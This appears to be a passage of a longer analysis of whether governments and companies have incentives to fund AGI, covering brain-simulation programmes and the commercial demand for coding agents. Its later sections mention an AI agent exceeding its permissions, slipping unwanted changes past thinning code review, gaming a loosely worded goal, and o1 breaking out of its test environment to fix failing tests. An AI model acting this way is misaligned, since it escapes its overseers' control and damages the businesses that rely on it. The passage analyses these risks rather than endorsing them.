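Governments may care a lot about AGI even if they spend little on it. If companies are already spending hundreds of billions of dollars, an extra $10 billion from the state may bring AGI only slightly closer, and the government can buy the result later or use the law to control it. It can also try to slow its rivals. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, which costs chipmakers substantial sales but costs the Treasury comparatively little. Levin and Maas had listed a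 sudden nationalistic turn in AI policy among the signs that a government believed AGI was within reach, but a government worried only about better drones and codebreaking would also have had reason to restrict chip sales.

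## National brain-simulation projects

Before chatbots attracted hundreds of billions of dollars, people who thought governments wanted AGI could cite public spending on brain research. The European Union had promised €1 billion to a project whose founder said he would simulate the human brain, and two of the four largest projects in the 2020 survey of AGI projects were brain projects. A working copy of a human brain would be an AGI under almost any definition, so a government that funded one would be funding AGI even if its officials never used the term.

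### From a brain to a program

A brain simulation is a computer model of some or all of a brain's neurons and connections. A whole-brain emulation is a simulation complete enough to reproduce the behaviour of a particular brain, so an emulation of an accountant could do accounts. Its makers would need to know how single neurons behave and to copy the rest of the brain in enough detail, but they would not need a theory of intelligence.

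Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom set out the steps for simulating a brain in a 2008 roadmap. Researchers would first scan a preserved brain, for example by cutting it into slices far thinner than a hair and photographing each one with an electron microscope. To turn the images into a model, software would trace every neuron from slice to slice and record its synapses, the junctions where it passes signals to other neurons. The result would be a wiring diagram, or connectome. The model would also need each neuron's electrical properties and each synapse's strength, which the images show only indirectly.

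The last step is to run the model. In a common simplified version, each neuron obeys the equation

τ · dV/dt = −(V − V₀) + R·I

V is the neuron's voltage, V₀ its resting voltage, I the current from other neurons, R the neuron's resistance, and τ a measure of how slowly it reacts. When V reaches a threshold, the neuron fires, sends a signal to its neighbours and returns to rest. Suppose a neuron rests at −65 millivolts, fires at −50 and has a τ of 20 milliseconds. If its input would raise the voltage by 20 millivolts in the absence of firing, it reaches the threshold after 20 × ln(20/5), or about 28 milliseconds, so it fires about 36 times a second. The computer has to repeat this calculation for every neuron and deliver every signal. More realistic models divide each neuron into many parts with separate voltages, which takes far more computing.

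In *Simulation of Large-Scale Brain Models*, the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich recounts that in October 2005 he finished simulating a model the size of a human brain, with 100 billion neurons and almost a quadrillion synapses. One second of activity took 50 days to simulate on 27 processors, so the model ran about 4.3 million times slower than a brain. Running it at the speed of a brain would have taken about 117 million of the same processors, even if they could have shared the work perfectly.

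Izhikevich's model produced some of the rhythms found in real brains, but it did not reproduce the wiring of any real brain. According to a description in Acamedia's *Large brain simulations*, it also left out plasticity, the changes in synapses through which brains learn, and served as a benchmark for the resources that models of this size need. It showed that a small cluster of computers could run a simulation that large, though slowly.

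Faster computers soon reduced the delay. In 2013 a team using Japan's K computer simulated 1.73 billion neurons, about 2% of the number in a human brain, with 10.4 trillion synapses. RIKEN (2013), the Japanese research institute, reported that simulating one second of activity took 40 minutes on 82,944 processors, which is 2,400 times slower than real time.

### Blue Brain

The Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne and IBM started the Blue Brain Project in 2005, under the neuroscientist Henry Markram. It spent a larger share of its budget on simulation than any other national project. It first modeled a column of about 10,000 neurons and 100 million synapses from a rat's neocortex, the outer part of the brain. In 2015 the team published a more detailed reconstruction, with about 31,000 neurons. Switzerland's federal government was the main funder, contributing roughly 20 million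 francs a year in the 2010s. The project closed at the end of 2024.

Blue Brain worked on rodents, and its stated purpose was to understand the brain and its diseases. Markram publicly promised much more. He told a TED conference in July 2009 that he could simulate a human brain within ten years and would then send a hologram to talk to the audience. Ten years later, *The Human Brain Project Hasn't Lived Up to Its Promise* (2019) noted that he had not succeeded. By then, his promise had helped to win a much larger grant.

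### The Human Brain Project and its budget

The European Commission chose the Human Brain Project as one of its first two "flagships", large research programmes meant to strengthen European industry as well as science. The project ran from October 2013 to September 2023. According to its entry in CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, it would use computing to understand the brain and its diseases "and ultimately to emulate its computational capabilities". Bio-IT World's *Human Brain Project Faces Growing Skepticism from Neuroscientists* (2014) described its central aim as simulating the entire human brain and put the planned budget at €1.19 billion.

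The project received about half of that. Most accounts of its finances give a figure of €607 million, but they disagree about who paid it. *Human Brain Project 10 Years Assessment* (Pipa, Chiappalone and colleagues, 2024), a review written for the European Commission, calls the whole sum EU funding. The project's final report, *Pioneering Digital Neuroscience*, says that it includes contributions from partners, and the European Office of Cyprus's *Final Human Brain Project Summit* attributes only €406 million to the EU.

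The individual grants support the lower figure. The Commission gave €54 million for the first phase, €89 million for the two years from April 2016 (reported in Nanowerk's *Human Brain Project receives 89 million euros from the European Commission*) and €88 million for the next two. It signed a €150 million grant for the final phase, according to Forschungszentrum Jülich's *Human Brain Project announces new phase* (2020), and gave a separate €25 million for supercomputing services. These grants total €406 million, so universities, companies and national governments contributed about €201 million. The EU paid around €41 million a year, not much more than Japan spent each year on the Fifth Generation project three decades earlier, even before adjusting for inflation.

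This money paid for more than simulation. The project began with six computing platforms, for brain data, simulation, supercomputing, medical records, brain-inspired chips and robots. Exact shares for each purpose would mean little because the same work often served several. For instance, researchers simulated individual patients' brains to help surgeons treat epilepsy.

The final grant covered three scientific areas (brain networks, consciousness and artificial neural networks) and a shared research platform called EBRAINS. Artificial neural networks would have received, as a rough upper limit, a third of the money, or €50 million over three years.

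### The open letter and the reorganisation

Neuroscientists had doubted from the beginning that anyone knew enough to simulate a human brain. The dispute escalated in 2014, when Markram and the other two members of the executive committee cut much of the project's research on cognitive functions such as memory and thought. A network of 18 laboratories left as a result, according to Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer*, reprinted from *Nature*.

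On 7 July 2014, 154 European neuroscientists sent the European Commission an open letter. The *Open message to the European Commission concerning the Human Brain Project* (2014) supported spending public money on understanding the brain but called the project divisive. Its signatories criticised the project's approach as narrow and its management as secretive, and threatened a boycott. More than 500 people had signed by 10 July, according to Science|Business' *Brainstorm* (2014), and over 750 by September.

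Zachary Mainen, one of the signatories, is quoted in Scientific American's *Neuroscientists Threaten to Boycott the Human Brain Project* as calling the project a narrow computing effort with no realistic plan for understanding the brain. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said its researchers had no idea how to make such a large system learn. If both were right, the project had strayed from neuroscience without becoming a plausible route to AI.

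The project's leaders answered that a simulated brain was a target, and that the benefits would come from the technology needed to reach it. But they agreed to mediation in September 2014. In February 2015 the project's board voted to dissolve the three-person executive committee, and a larger board took its place. A committee of 27 experts reported in March. According to Pipa and colleagues, it told the project to choose concrete goals it could reach in the time available, concentrate on fewer activities, and bring back research on cognition.

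The Commission continued to fund the project. Its next agreement strengthened the project's management and the role of cognitive research, according to insideHPC's *European Commission Funds Human Brain Project through 2020* (2015), which still put the overall budget at €1 billion. The dispute therefore shows that the Commission would support research with distant benefits even after hundreds of specialists had objected, but did not insist on the simulated human brain that had made the project famous.

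### What the project produced

The Human Brain Project produced over 3,000 publications, 12 companies and a three-dimensional atlas with maps of more than 200 brain areas, but it never simulated a whole human brain in cellular detail. By September 2023, its research platform, EBRAINS, had 8,475 returning users. Its epilepsy models led to a clinical trial with 356 patients, which was still running when the project ended.

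Pipa and colleagues judged simulation to be among the project's most successful activities, mainly because researchers could now connect models of single neurons with models that treat an entire brain region as one unit, which need much less computing. Their review is generally favourable, which makes its criticisms more informative. They found the work on brain-inspired AI fragmented, with little direct effect on the applications that the original proposal had promised. They also found that simulations of large networks in cellular detail were too slow for research on learning and development. Supercomputers typically needed several minutes to simulate one second, and at five minutes per second, a year of experience would take 300 years to simulate.

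The project tried to solve this problem with neuromorphic computers, whose chips imitate networks of neurons. It made two existing machines, SpiNNaker and BrainScaleS, available to outside researchers. SpiNNaker runs at the speed of a brain, and BrainScaleS runs about 10,000 times faster. A company in Dresden now sells a successor to SpiNNaker. Neuromorphic computing was the part of the project most clearly connected to AI, but the leading developers still train their models on ordinary AI chips.

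Scientists interviewed for the *Nature* article were more critical than the Commission's reviewers. Yves Frégnac, a member of the project, complained of seeing only "bits of the brain", and Fred Wolf, who left after signing the open letter, had expected a conceptual breakthrough from ten years of work. Timothy O'Leary, who was not involved in the project, doubted that it would have been funded without a "ridiculously ambitious goal". If he was right, the idea of an artificial brain influenced the politicians and officials who approved the budget, although most of the researchers they funded then worked on other things.

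The Commission's later decisions are consistent with this. In March 2023 it rejected a request for €38 million to keep EBRAINS running, then reopened the competition, and by January 2024 it had granted that amount for work until 2026. It was paying to maintain a service for brain researchers, and the budget was much smaller than in the project's last phase.

### The United States, China and Japan

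President Obama announced the American BRAIN Initiative in 2013 with a budget of around $100 million for the first year. DARPA, the agency behind Strategic Computing, was to provide about half. The National Institutes of Health, which fund medical research, soon became the main funder and spent more than $3 billion on the initiative in its first ten years. Their 2023 budget for it was $680 million, slightly more than the Human Brain Project received from all sources in a decade.

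Most of this money paid for instruments and the experiments that used them. According to Scientific American, the initiative concentrates on tools to catalogue, monitor and measure the brain. In 2023, the NIH announced $150 million over five years for better ways of mapping connections, with a complete map of a mouse's brain as one long-term goal. The ultimate purpose was medical, and simulation had a small role. The NIH budget for the initiative fell to $402 million in 2024 and $321 million in 2025, largely because a 2016 law had provided extra money that varied from year to year. A government that saw this work as its path to AGI would probably not have let the budget halve during an AI boom.

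One part of the American effort did have AI as its goal. IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research arm, spent about $100 million on MICrONS, a programme to map a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex and use the findings to improve machine learning. IARPA wanted to learn the brain's methods and did not plan to copy an entire brain.

The China Brain Project gives AI a more prominent place than the other countries' projects do, so it better supports the claim that states fund brain research to get AI. China approved it in 2016 as a 15-year programme, though large-scale funding began only in 2021. Its planners describe it as one body with two wings. The body is research into how the brain produces thought, and the wings are brain disease and brain-inspired computing. Reports at the time put its planned budget at 5 billion yuan, about $746 million, for the five years to 2025, but this figure does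 not show how much reached each wing. Most brain-inspired computing also aims at better chips and algorithms, which a government could want without wanting AGI.

Japan's programme, Brain/MINDS (Brain Mapping by Integrated Neurotechnologies for Disease Studies), started in 2014 with about ¥3 billion for the first year and a plan to spend roughly ¥40 billion over ten years. Researchers map the brains of marmosets, small monkeys whose brains are more like ours than mouse brains are, and study psychiatric and neurological illness. A successor programme has continued the work since 2024, with more emphasis on digital models of the brain.

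| Project | Money | Period | Main uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue Brain | Roughly 20 million Swiss francs a year in the 2010s | 2005–2024 | Simulation of rodent brains |
| Human Brain Project | €406 million from the EU, about €201 million from partners | 2013–2023 | Shared data and computing, atlases, simulation, medicine, brain-inspired chips |
| US BRAIN Initiative | More than $3 billion from the NIH | First ten years | Instruments, mapping, medicine |
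| China Brain Project | About 5 billion yuan planned | 2021–2025 | Basic neuroscience, medicine, brain-inspired computing |
| Brain/MINDS (Japan) | About ¥40 billion planned | 2014–2024 | Mapping marmoset brains, medicine, instruments |

The five programmes together cost about $5 billion to $6 billion over two decades. Anthropic spent nearly twice as much on computing power between July and September 2026.

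### Whether states were paying for AGI

Most of this money funded neuroscience. Only Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project made simulating a brain a central aim, and the Human Brain Project turned to narrower goals within two years. Pipa and colleagues note that its original proposal did not mention AI. The omission may not mean much, since a proposal to "emulate the computational capabilities of the brain" describes something like AGI in other words. But a government that wanted AGI for economic or military reasons would probably have asked whether the simulated brain could do useful work. The Commission's reviewers instead judged the project mainly by its science, its medical uses and the number of researchers who used its tools.

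The leading AI systems also came from a separate line of work that didn't require a map of a brain. The basic idea of artificial neural networks, simple units joined by adjustable connections, came from neuroscience in the 1940s. Language models learn from text, using chips first designed for computer graphics and a network design called the transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017. The Human Brain Project had been running for four years by then, but most of its AI research was still to come.

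Most of the brain projects' budgets were therefore at best AGI-relevant, and only small parts, such as MICrONS, had better AI as a stated aim. But the projects show that governments will sometimes fund a goal that is decades away and offers no product to sell along the way, so those two obstacles alone don't mean that nobody would pay for AGI. Five governments or groups of governments paid for work towards a complete model of the brain or for the neuroscience it would need. Their reasons included curiosity, prestige and the hope of treating disease. However, they spent tens or hundreds of millions of dollars a year, which is enough to support a field of research but far too little to build a frontier AI system at today's prices.

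### Newer maps and simulations

Supporters of emulation can reply that the brain projects were premature, but that the maps they helped to pay for are now making emulation possible. In 2024 an international team published a wiring map of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 139,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. A map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, with about 166,000 neurons, followed in 2025. In April 2025 the MICrONS researchers published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex, with over 200,000 cells and 523 million synapses. They had also recorded the activity of about 75,000 of its neurons while the mouse was alive, so researchers can check whether a model built from the wiring behaves like the real tissue.

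Researchers have already used the fly's connectome to build a simple simulation. They gave every neuron much the same electrical properties, using an equation like the one above, and estimated the strength of each connection from its number of synapses. The model correctly predicted many of the neurons involved when a fly tastes sugar and extends its mouthparts to feed. In March 2026 a start-up called Eon Systems connected a similar model to a simulated fly body, which walked, groomed itself and fed. Separate software turned the brain's signals into leg movements, so the demonstration does not show that the wiring alone can produce the behaviour.

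Computers have improved too. In November 2025, American and Japanese researchers used the Fugaku supercomputer to simulate a mouse's entire cortex, with about 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses. Simulating one second of activity took about 32 seconds. The network was much smaller than the one simulated on the K computer in 2013, but each neuron was far more detailed. Researchers at Jülich in Germany have since reported that the JUPITER supercomputer could run a network of 20 billion simpler neurons, about as many as there are in the human cortex.

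These results make emulation look more feasible than it did when the Human Brain Project began, but they also show how much work remains. A mouse's brain is about 500 times the size of the MICrONS sample, and a human brain is more than a million times its size. By one estimate, a detailed human connectome would fill a zettabyte, or a billion terabytes. A map also doesn't guarantee a working copy. Biologists mapped the 302 neurons of the roundworm *C. elegans* in the 1980s, and they still cannot fully explain how those neurons produce the worm's behaviour. Size alone does even less than a map to make a simulation work like a brain, as Izhikevich's simulation had already shown.

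A government that wanted AGI soon would therefore have little reason to choose emulation over language models, which already do paid work. It might choose emulation if it believed language models would stop improving or a copied human mind would be safer. Otherwise, the recent brain maps strengthen the medical and scientific case for brain research much more than the incentive to reach AGI through it.

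### The Astera Institute

A private donor is now explicitly funding work on AGI, which most of the national projects avoided. In February 2026 the Astera Institute, a nonprofit founded by the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, announced more than $1 billion over the coming decade for brain-inspired AGI research. In *Dileep George joins Astera to lead its neuro-inspired AGI effort*, McCaleb (2026) named George, a former Google DeepMind researcher, as head of the work. George's team will work alongside neuroscientists led by Doris Tsao, who studies how the brain turns signals from the eyes into perception. McCaleb has pledged a further $600 million for neuroscience.

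Astera hopes to build new AI systems on principles found in the brain, without copying a brain neuron by neuron. It wants to find the principles that let people learn from a few examples, keep learning throughout their lives and pursue a goal through many steps. McCaleb argues that current AI systems do these things badly, and that commercial investment is so concentrated on transformers that the field could miss a better method. Astera's *Neuro-AI* calls the brain "living proof" that a more efficient kind of intelligence is possible. That is a good argument that another method exists, but it gives little indication of how long the method would take to develop or whether $1 billion will be enough.

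Astera's commitment is strong evidence of an incentive in one respect, because it has given up most of the usual ways of profiting from success. McCaleb promises open science and writes that progress on AGI is better shared across the field than kept within one organisation. He also presents brain-inspired systems as a way to make AGI safer and easier to align with human values. Curiosity and benevolence seem to explain the spending better than profit does.

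At $100 million a year, Astera would spend more on brain-inspired AGI than the Human Brain Project spent annually on everything it did. Anthropic spent as much on computing power in a single day in the third quarter of 2026. McCaleb could change his mind over the ten years of the commitment he announced, but Astera has at least promised the money explicitly to AGI.

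## Demand for assistants and autonomous agents

McCaleb can afford to fund research that may take decades, but most of AI developers' customers want help with this week's work. They buy answers, drafts and bug fixes, and few ask for a machine that pursues goals. But they may still be paying for one if it does the work better or more cheaply than anything else.

### Why useful work might require agents

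In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith asked whether people would have strong incentives to build AI systems that make and carry out plans based on a model of the world. He was most interested in systems that understand what they could do with more money, computing power or influence over people. He thought three things would push developers towards them.

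One is usefulness, to which he gave the most weight. Planning is a very general way to get a particular result, especially in unfamiliar surroundings with little room for trial and error. Selling a new product and running a scientific experiment both take planning, as do many of the smaller tasks within them, such as deciding which information to gather.

Planners may also be the most efficient systems to build, even for work that could be done without them. Most useful tasks probably have little training data, so a developer might do better to train one planner with broad knowledge of the world and adapt it to each task than to automate the tasks one by one.

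Finally, planning may appear without anyone asking for it. A developer could train a system only to predict text and end up with one that makes plans internally, because planning helps it predict. Carlsmith adds that the developer might not be able to tell whether this had happened.

Carlsmith compares the incentive to a market for tables. If flammable wood is the cheapest material, people who want tables will pay for flammable ones, even though they would pay just as much for fireproof ones. Similarly, someone who dislikes the idea of a machine with goals could still finance one. But this holds only while no machine without goals is available at the same price, and he gives several reasons why one might be. Translating a document or classifying a protein does not seem to require planning. Specialised systems may need less planning, and the dangers of planning agents could put buyers off.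 He also warns that people have a poor record of predicting which abilities a machine needs for a task by looking at how humans do it.

### One software fault, two products

The difference between a tool and an agent is easy to see when an engineer has to find out why an online shop is charging some customers twice.

With a chatbot, the engineer guesses which files matter, pastes them into the conversation and asks what could be wrong. The chatbot suggests a change, and the engineer makes it and runs the tests. One fails, so the engineer pastes the error message back. The chatbot may have more knowledge of payment software than the engineer, but the engineer has to do the work between each answer and the next question.

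Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, contrast this copying and pasting with the coding agents that appeared in early 2025. These agents search the code, edit several files, run tests and revise their work while the developer watches. Newer agents can take a task, work on a remote computer without supervision, and return a finished set of changes for the developer to review.

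Such an agent, if told to fix the double charge, might begin by trying to reproduce the fault, a subgoal it chose itself. It finds that customers pay twice when they press the button twice, and records this in its notes. Its first repair breaks the refund software, so it undoes the change and tries another. The following times are invented to illustrate how much time the engineer saves.

| Part of the job | What replaces the engineer's work | Engineer's minutes with a chatbot | Engineer's minutes with an agent |
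|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding what to do next | Subgoals | 30 | 5, to write the instruction |
| Copying code, errors and earlier findings | Memory | 20 | 0 |
| Running tests and asking again | Persistence | 45 | 0 |
| Checking the finished repair | Nothing | 25 | 35 |
| Total | | 120 | 40 |

If the engineer costs $90 an hour, the agent saves $120 of labour, so the shop should be willing to pay up to $120 more for it than for the chatbot. Most of the saving comes from the agent's persistence and use of subgoals, which also make it seem to be pursuing a goal. Checking takes longer with the agent because the engineer did not watch the repair being made. If checking took 115 minutes, the saving would disappear.

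### The person as a bottleneck

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern Branwen argues that tools will lose to agents both commercially and in intelligence. The commercial argument relies on Amdahl's law, under which speeding up one part of a process helps less and less as the other parts take up more of the time. If a person's decisions account for half the delay in a trading system, even an infinitely fast algorithm can only double the system's speed. If the agent in the example took 20 minutes to make its repair, a faster one could shorten the hour by at most a third. The engineer would still need 40 minutes, so the shop could save more time only by having the engineer do less.

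Branwen illustrates this with advanced chess, in which people play with the help of computers. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later, players mainly picked from the computer's suggestions, and from about 2007 they increasingly lost because of their own mistakes, some as simple as clicking the wrong square. Chess shows how quickly a human supervisor can become a liability. But a bad move only loses a game, while payroll mistakes are more serious, so a company could reasonably keep a person in charge of its payroll long after the machine had become better on average.

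The argument about intelligence is that a system gives better answers if it can choose what to look at, which data to collect and how long to think. For example, researchers who check a medical trial's results as they arrive can often stop it after a fraction of the patients a fixed-size trial would need. Branwen adds that an agent should never do worse than a tool, because it can always behave like one by taking no action except answering questions. As Branwen acknowledges, this assumes that the agent can learn when not to act. Many of the essay's examples also concern choices inside the machine, such as which data to learn from. A developer could allow these choices without letting the system spend money or send an email.

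*Tools want to become agents* argues that when an owner asks a tool for the best plan to reach a goal, the best plan may be to let the tool do the job. The tool is one of the resources available, and perhaps the most capable. The owner can refuse, but may then have to settle for a worse plan.

Chan and colleagues expect agents to be cheaper than tools because they need less human labour, and sometimes better because users do not tell them how to do the work. Their example is the Go program AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 partly through a move that baffled human observers. Companies had begun to choose such systems before ChatGPT, with Google using reinforcement learning to control the cooling of its data centres and YouTube using it to recommend videos. Those systems pursued a target over many steps, but each did only one kind of job, so demand for agents does not necessarily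 imply demand for AGI.

Chan and colleagues also fear that armies will race to adopt agents, because an army that waits for human decisions may lose to one that does not. Prestige is another incentive. They quote Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, who called creating beings far more intelligent than people "a great and glorious goal".

These are reasons to expect an incentive, but they don't show how large it is. As late as July 2024, AI Impacts' *How large are economic incentives for agentic AI over tool AI?* was a single sentence that called agentic systems likely to be commercially desirable and gave no figures.

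### People working with tools

In the early 2010s, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, made the best-known case for building tools rather than agents. He observed that Google Maps scores the possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver decides whether to take it. An agent can also calculate which action would best serve a purpose, but it then carries out the action itself. If programmers can separate the calculation from the action, customers can get equally good advice without giving up control.

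This argument is strong when decisions are rare, important and quick to carry out. A company considering a merger, for example, wants advice and loses nothing by signing the papers itself. Fixing the double charge, however, takes dozens of small actions. An engineer who had to approve every search and test would save little time and would probably stop reading the requests.

Carlsmith describes how a company could automate a chief executive's strategy by combining several systems. One would propose plans, another would predict their effect on earnings, and a third would predict whether a panel of people would consider them legal and ethical. A fourth would divide the chosen plan into tasks. No single system would be trying to raise the company's earnings, but together they would pursue that goal. People could do some of the work, including the checks, but Carlsmith expects companies to be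 tempted to automate these parts too, because people would increasingly slow down the rest of the process.

Coding tools provide some evidence of how much autonomy adds. Demirer and colleagues studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for sharing and managing code, and compared those who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. They counted commits, which are saved sets of changes to code. Tools that complete a line of code as the developer types raised commits by 40%. Adding agents that the developer supervises brought the total gain to 140%, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180%.

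Supervised agents therefore raised commits by about 70% over autocomplete, while unsupervised agents added only about another 17%. This partly supports Karnofsky, because most of the gain was available to developers who kept supervising, although they were supervising agents rather than using tools in his sense. Unsupervised agents are also newer, so developers have had less time to learn which tasks to give them.

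### Users, customers and task length

OpenAI reported in February 2026 that ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users, of whom about 50 million paid for a subscription. This is strong demand for general-purpose AI, but the user count does not measure how many people want an agent, because it includes people who use ChatGPT as a tool, for example to get a recipe or improve a cover letter.

Agents have far fewer users than chatbots. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) reports a survey of 1,260 social scientists, in which 81% had tried chatbots in their research but only 20% had adopted agents that write and run the code for an analysis. The gap is partly due to the wording, since people can try a tool without adopting it.

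Large companies are adopting agents faster than smaller ones. In *The state of AI in 2026*, a survey for the consulting firm McKinsey, Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) asked 1,719 people about their employers' use of AI. Among organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue, 40% were expanding their use of agents beyond trials, up from 27% a year earlier. Among smaller organisations, the share stayed at 22%. Agents were most common in computing departments, knowledge management and software engineering.

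Software also provides the clearest revenue figures. In February 2026 Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, accounted for over $2.5 billion of the company's $14 billion in annualised revenue, or about 18%. The total share from agents was higher, because other companies build agents on Anthropic's models and pay for each use.

Estimates of the share of code written by agents vary widely. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research (2026)* found traces of AI in 17% of the pull requests (proposed sets of changes to a program) at 224 organisations that develop AI. This is a minimum, because developers can remove the traces or never leave any. At one enthusiastic software company, described below, the share of pull requests labelled as AI-written reached about 90%.

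METR, a research organisation, measures the length of the tasks that AI can do. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put this at one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and more than five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months later. A correction in March lowered the figures for recent models by up to a fifth. By May the estimate for Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours, which is about the longest METR can reliably measure with its tasks.

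An agent that succeeds 50% of the time can still be worth paying for if its mistakes are easy to spot. Suppose a job takes an engineer 12 hours, and checking an agent's attempt takes one. If the engineer tries the agent first, the job takes one hour when the agent succeeds and 13 when it fails. The average is seven hours, a saving of five. If checking took six hours, there would be no saving. METR's tasks have clear instructions and mostly automatic scoring, so attempts at them are easier to check than much office work.

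Longer jobs also tend to need a wider range of abilities. Fully resolving the double charge means reading the complaints, repairing the code, working out the refunds and writing to the customers. Chan and colleagues expect agents that can work in many fields to find more practical uses. The demand for agents is therefore some reason to build more general systems, but so far most of the evidence for that demand comes from programming.

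### From more code to more profit

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (Hao He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company that strongly encouraged its engineers to use AI. The company paid for coding agents without limiting their use, and in June 2025 its chief technology officer told the engineers to double the number of pull requests they completed within a year.

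They reached the target in the tenth month. The average rose from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Not all of this was due to AI, so He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after the developer adopted it, and allowed for changes that affected everyone in the same month. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46% at the level of use reached in April 2026. Two stricter methods gave average effects since adoption of about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues think these methods understate a gain that grows with practice. In code from before 2022, they found no clear gain.

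The company's monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, which is good evidence of demand. On the main estimate, the $856 bought about 14 extra pull requests, at roughly $60 each. Many engineers cost more than that per hour, so the spending could be worthwhile even if most of the extra changes were minor.

The $60 does not include the cost of reviewing the code. Pull requests at the company tripled, while the number of people reviewing them grew by only half. People reviewed 68% of them, down from 89%, and automated reviewers covered most of the rest. Developers did not reverse a larger share of the changes afterwards, which suggests that quality had not collapsed. But He and colleagues could not measure what the additional code was worth to the company's customers.

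Demirer and colleagues found that the gain shrank at each later stage of the work. The tools that raised commits by 180% raised the number of projects developers worked on by 50% and the number of finished versions they released by 30%. Four large app marketplaces had more new apps, but total use of new apps did not rise.

They explain the shrinkage with a model in which each stage combines the output of the stage before it with human effort. People have to review, coordinate and choose, and more code is a poor substitute for this. If people do the same amount of work as before, and AI multiplies the output of one stage by A, the output of the next stage is multiplied by

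[θ·A⁻³ + (1 − θ)]^(−1/3)

The exponents follow from an estimate of how poorly code substitutes for human effort. θ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how strongly the next stage's output responds to a small increase in its input. With θ at 0.5, doubling the amount of code raises the next stage's output by 21%. Ten times as much code raises it by 26%, and an unlimited supply would add almost nothing more.

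This makes today's agents less valuable than the amount of code they write would suggest. But it also gives developers a strong reason to build agents that can do the later stages, such as deciding which features to add and whether a product is ready. These decisions require judgement about people and markets as well as code. Demirer and colleagues' results are consistent with Branwen's view that the person becomes the bottleneck, and they suggest that the largest rewards may come from building systems more general than today's.

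Most companies have yet to see much profit from AI. Tinkoff and colleagues report that 37% of respondents attributed at least some of their organisation's operating profit to AI, about the same as the year before. Only about 6% credited AI with at least 5% of profit and called its effect significant. Yet 80% said AI had made them personally more productive.

Profits from AI may have changed even though the figure stayed at 37%, because the survey counts a company that gained 1% the same as one that gained 4%. Competition can also force companies to pass the benefits of AI on to customers, so the benefits don't show up in profits. 32% of respondents said their organisation had decided against buying some software because it could build its own with coding agents, which saves the organisation money but reduces the software seller's profit.

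Still, these explanations do not show that the profits will come. Around a fifth of respondents said operating costs were already limiting their use of AI, although most expected to invest more. If spending on AI keeps growing and few companies can find the benefit in their accounts, some will cut back. The evidence from 2026 supports strong demand for trying agents and for using them in programming, but it is much less certain that most other employers will keep paying for them.

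### Delegated goals within limits

These customers delegate a goal and expect the agent to stop when the job is done. Under Carlsmith's definition, a system can be a planning agent when given a task and have no objectives at other times. The agent that repaired the double charge needed subgoals, memory and persistence, but it needed no objectives after the tests passed.

Goals beyond the task would usually make an agent worth less. The shop saved $120 of labour on each repair. If the agent exceeded its permissions once in 1,000 repairs, at a cost of $200,000 each time, the expected damage would be $200 per repair, and the shop would be better off with the chatbot. If it did so once in 2,000 repairs, the expected damage would be $100, and the agent would be worth $20 more per repair than the chatbot, before its fee. A developer can therefore charge more for agents that stay within limits.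 OpenAI shelved a planned release in September 2026 after tests in which the model did not reliably stay within limits.

However, buyers can punish only what they notice. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%, while silent approvals stayed at about half. With fewer reviewers commenting, an agent whose code passed the tests would have had a better chance of getting an unwanted change through. The market rewards agents that appear to stay within their limits, which gives weaker protection than rewarding agents that actually do.

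### When the instructions run out

Long and loosely worded tasks make it harder to say whose goals an agent is pursuing. Chan and colleagues call this looseness underspecification and treat it as one of four marks of agency, along with acting directly on the world, behaving as if aimed at an objective, and planning over long periods. An agent told to "reduce complaints about payments this year" has much more to decide than one told to "fix the double charge," which has a clear goal and leaves only the method open. It could repair the software, offer generous refunds, or make the complaint form harder to find, which would reduce complaints but anger the manager who gave the instruction.

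The manager could rule out that option and every other bad one in advance, but writing such instructions takes the time the agent was supposed to save. People who buy agents for long tasks are therefore paying for them to work out part of the goal. Employers do the same with staff, but they can usually rely on an employee to know that hiding the form would be wrong.

*Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book about the dangers of superintelligence, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that developers cannot choose to make AI docile, because training a system to be more effective also tends to make it more driven. One of its examples is OpenAI's o1, which broke out of its test environment to fix tests that were not working. This behaviour was alarming, and it is good evidence that agents will use methods nobody approved. But o1 was still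 pursuing the task it had been given, so the episode is poor evidence that agents have goals of their own.

A sceptic can argue that no known process would give a machine such ends. Training adjusts a model's parameters so that its outputs score better, and nobody has identified when this would produce a wish that outlasts the task. Karnofsky thought it a category error to describe a tool as wanting something. When a language model talks about its desires, it may be imitating the people who wrote its training data. Chan and colleagues say such models can simulate these people strikingly well.

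The usual reply to the sceptic is evolution, which Carlsmith mentions in support of the idea that planning can appear without anyone asking for it. Natural selection has no aims and only favours organisms that leave more descendants. But it produced people, who plan deliberately and often want things that don't help them leave more descendants, such as fewer children. A process without aims can therefore produce creatures that have them, so the sceptic's claim is too strong as a general rule. This doesn't show that training a model has the same effect, and developers control training closely, whereas nobody controlled evolution.

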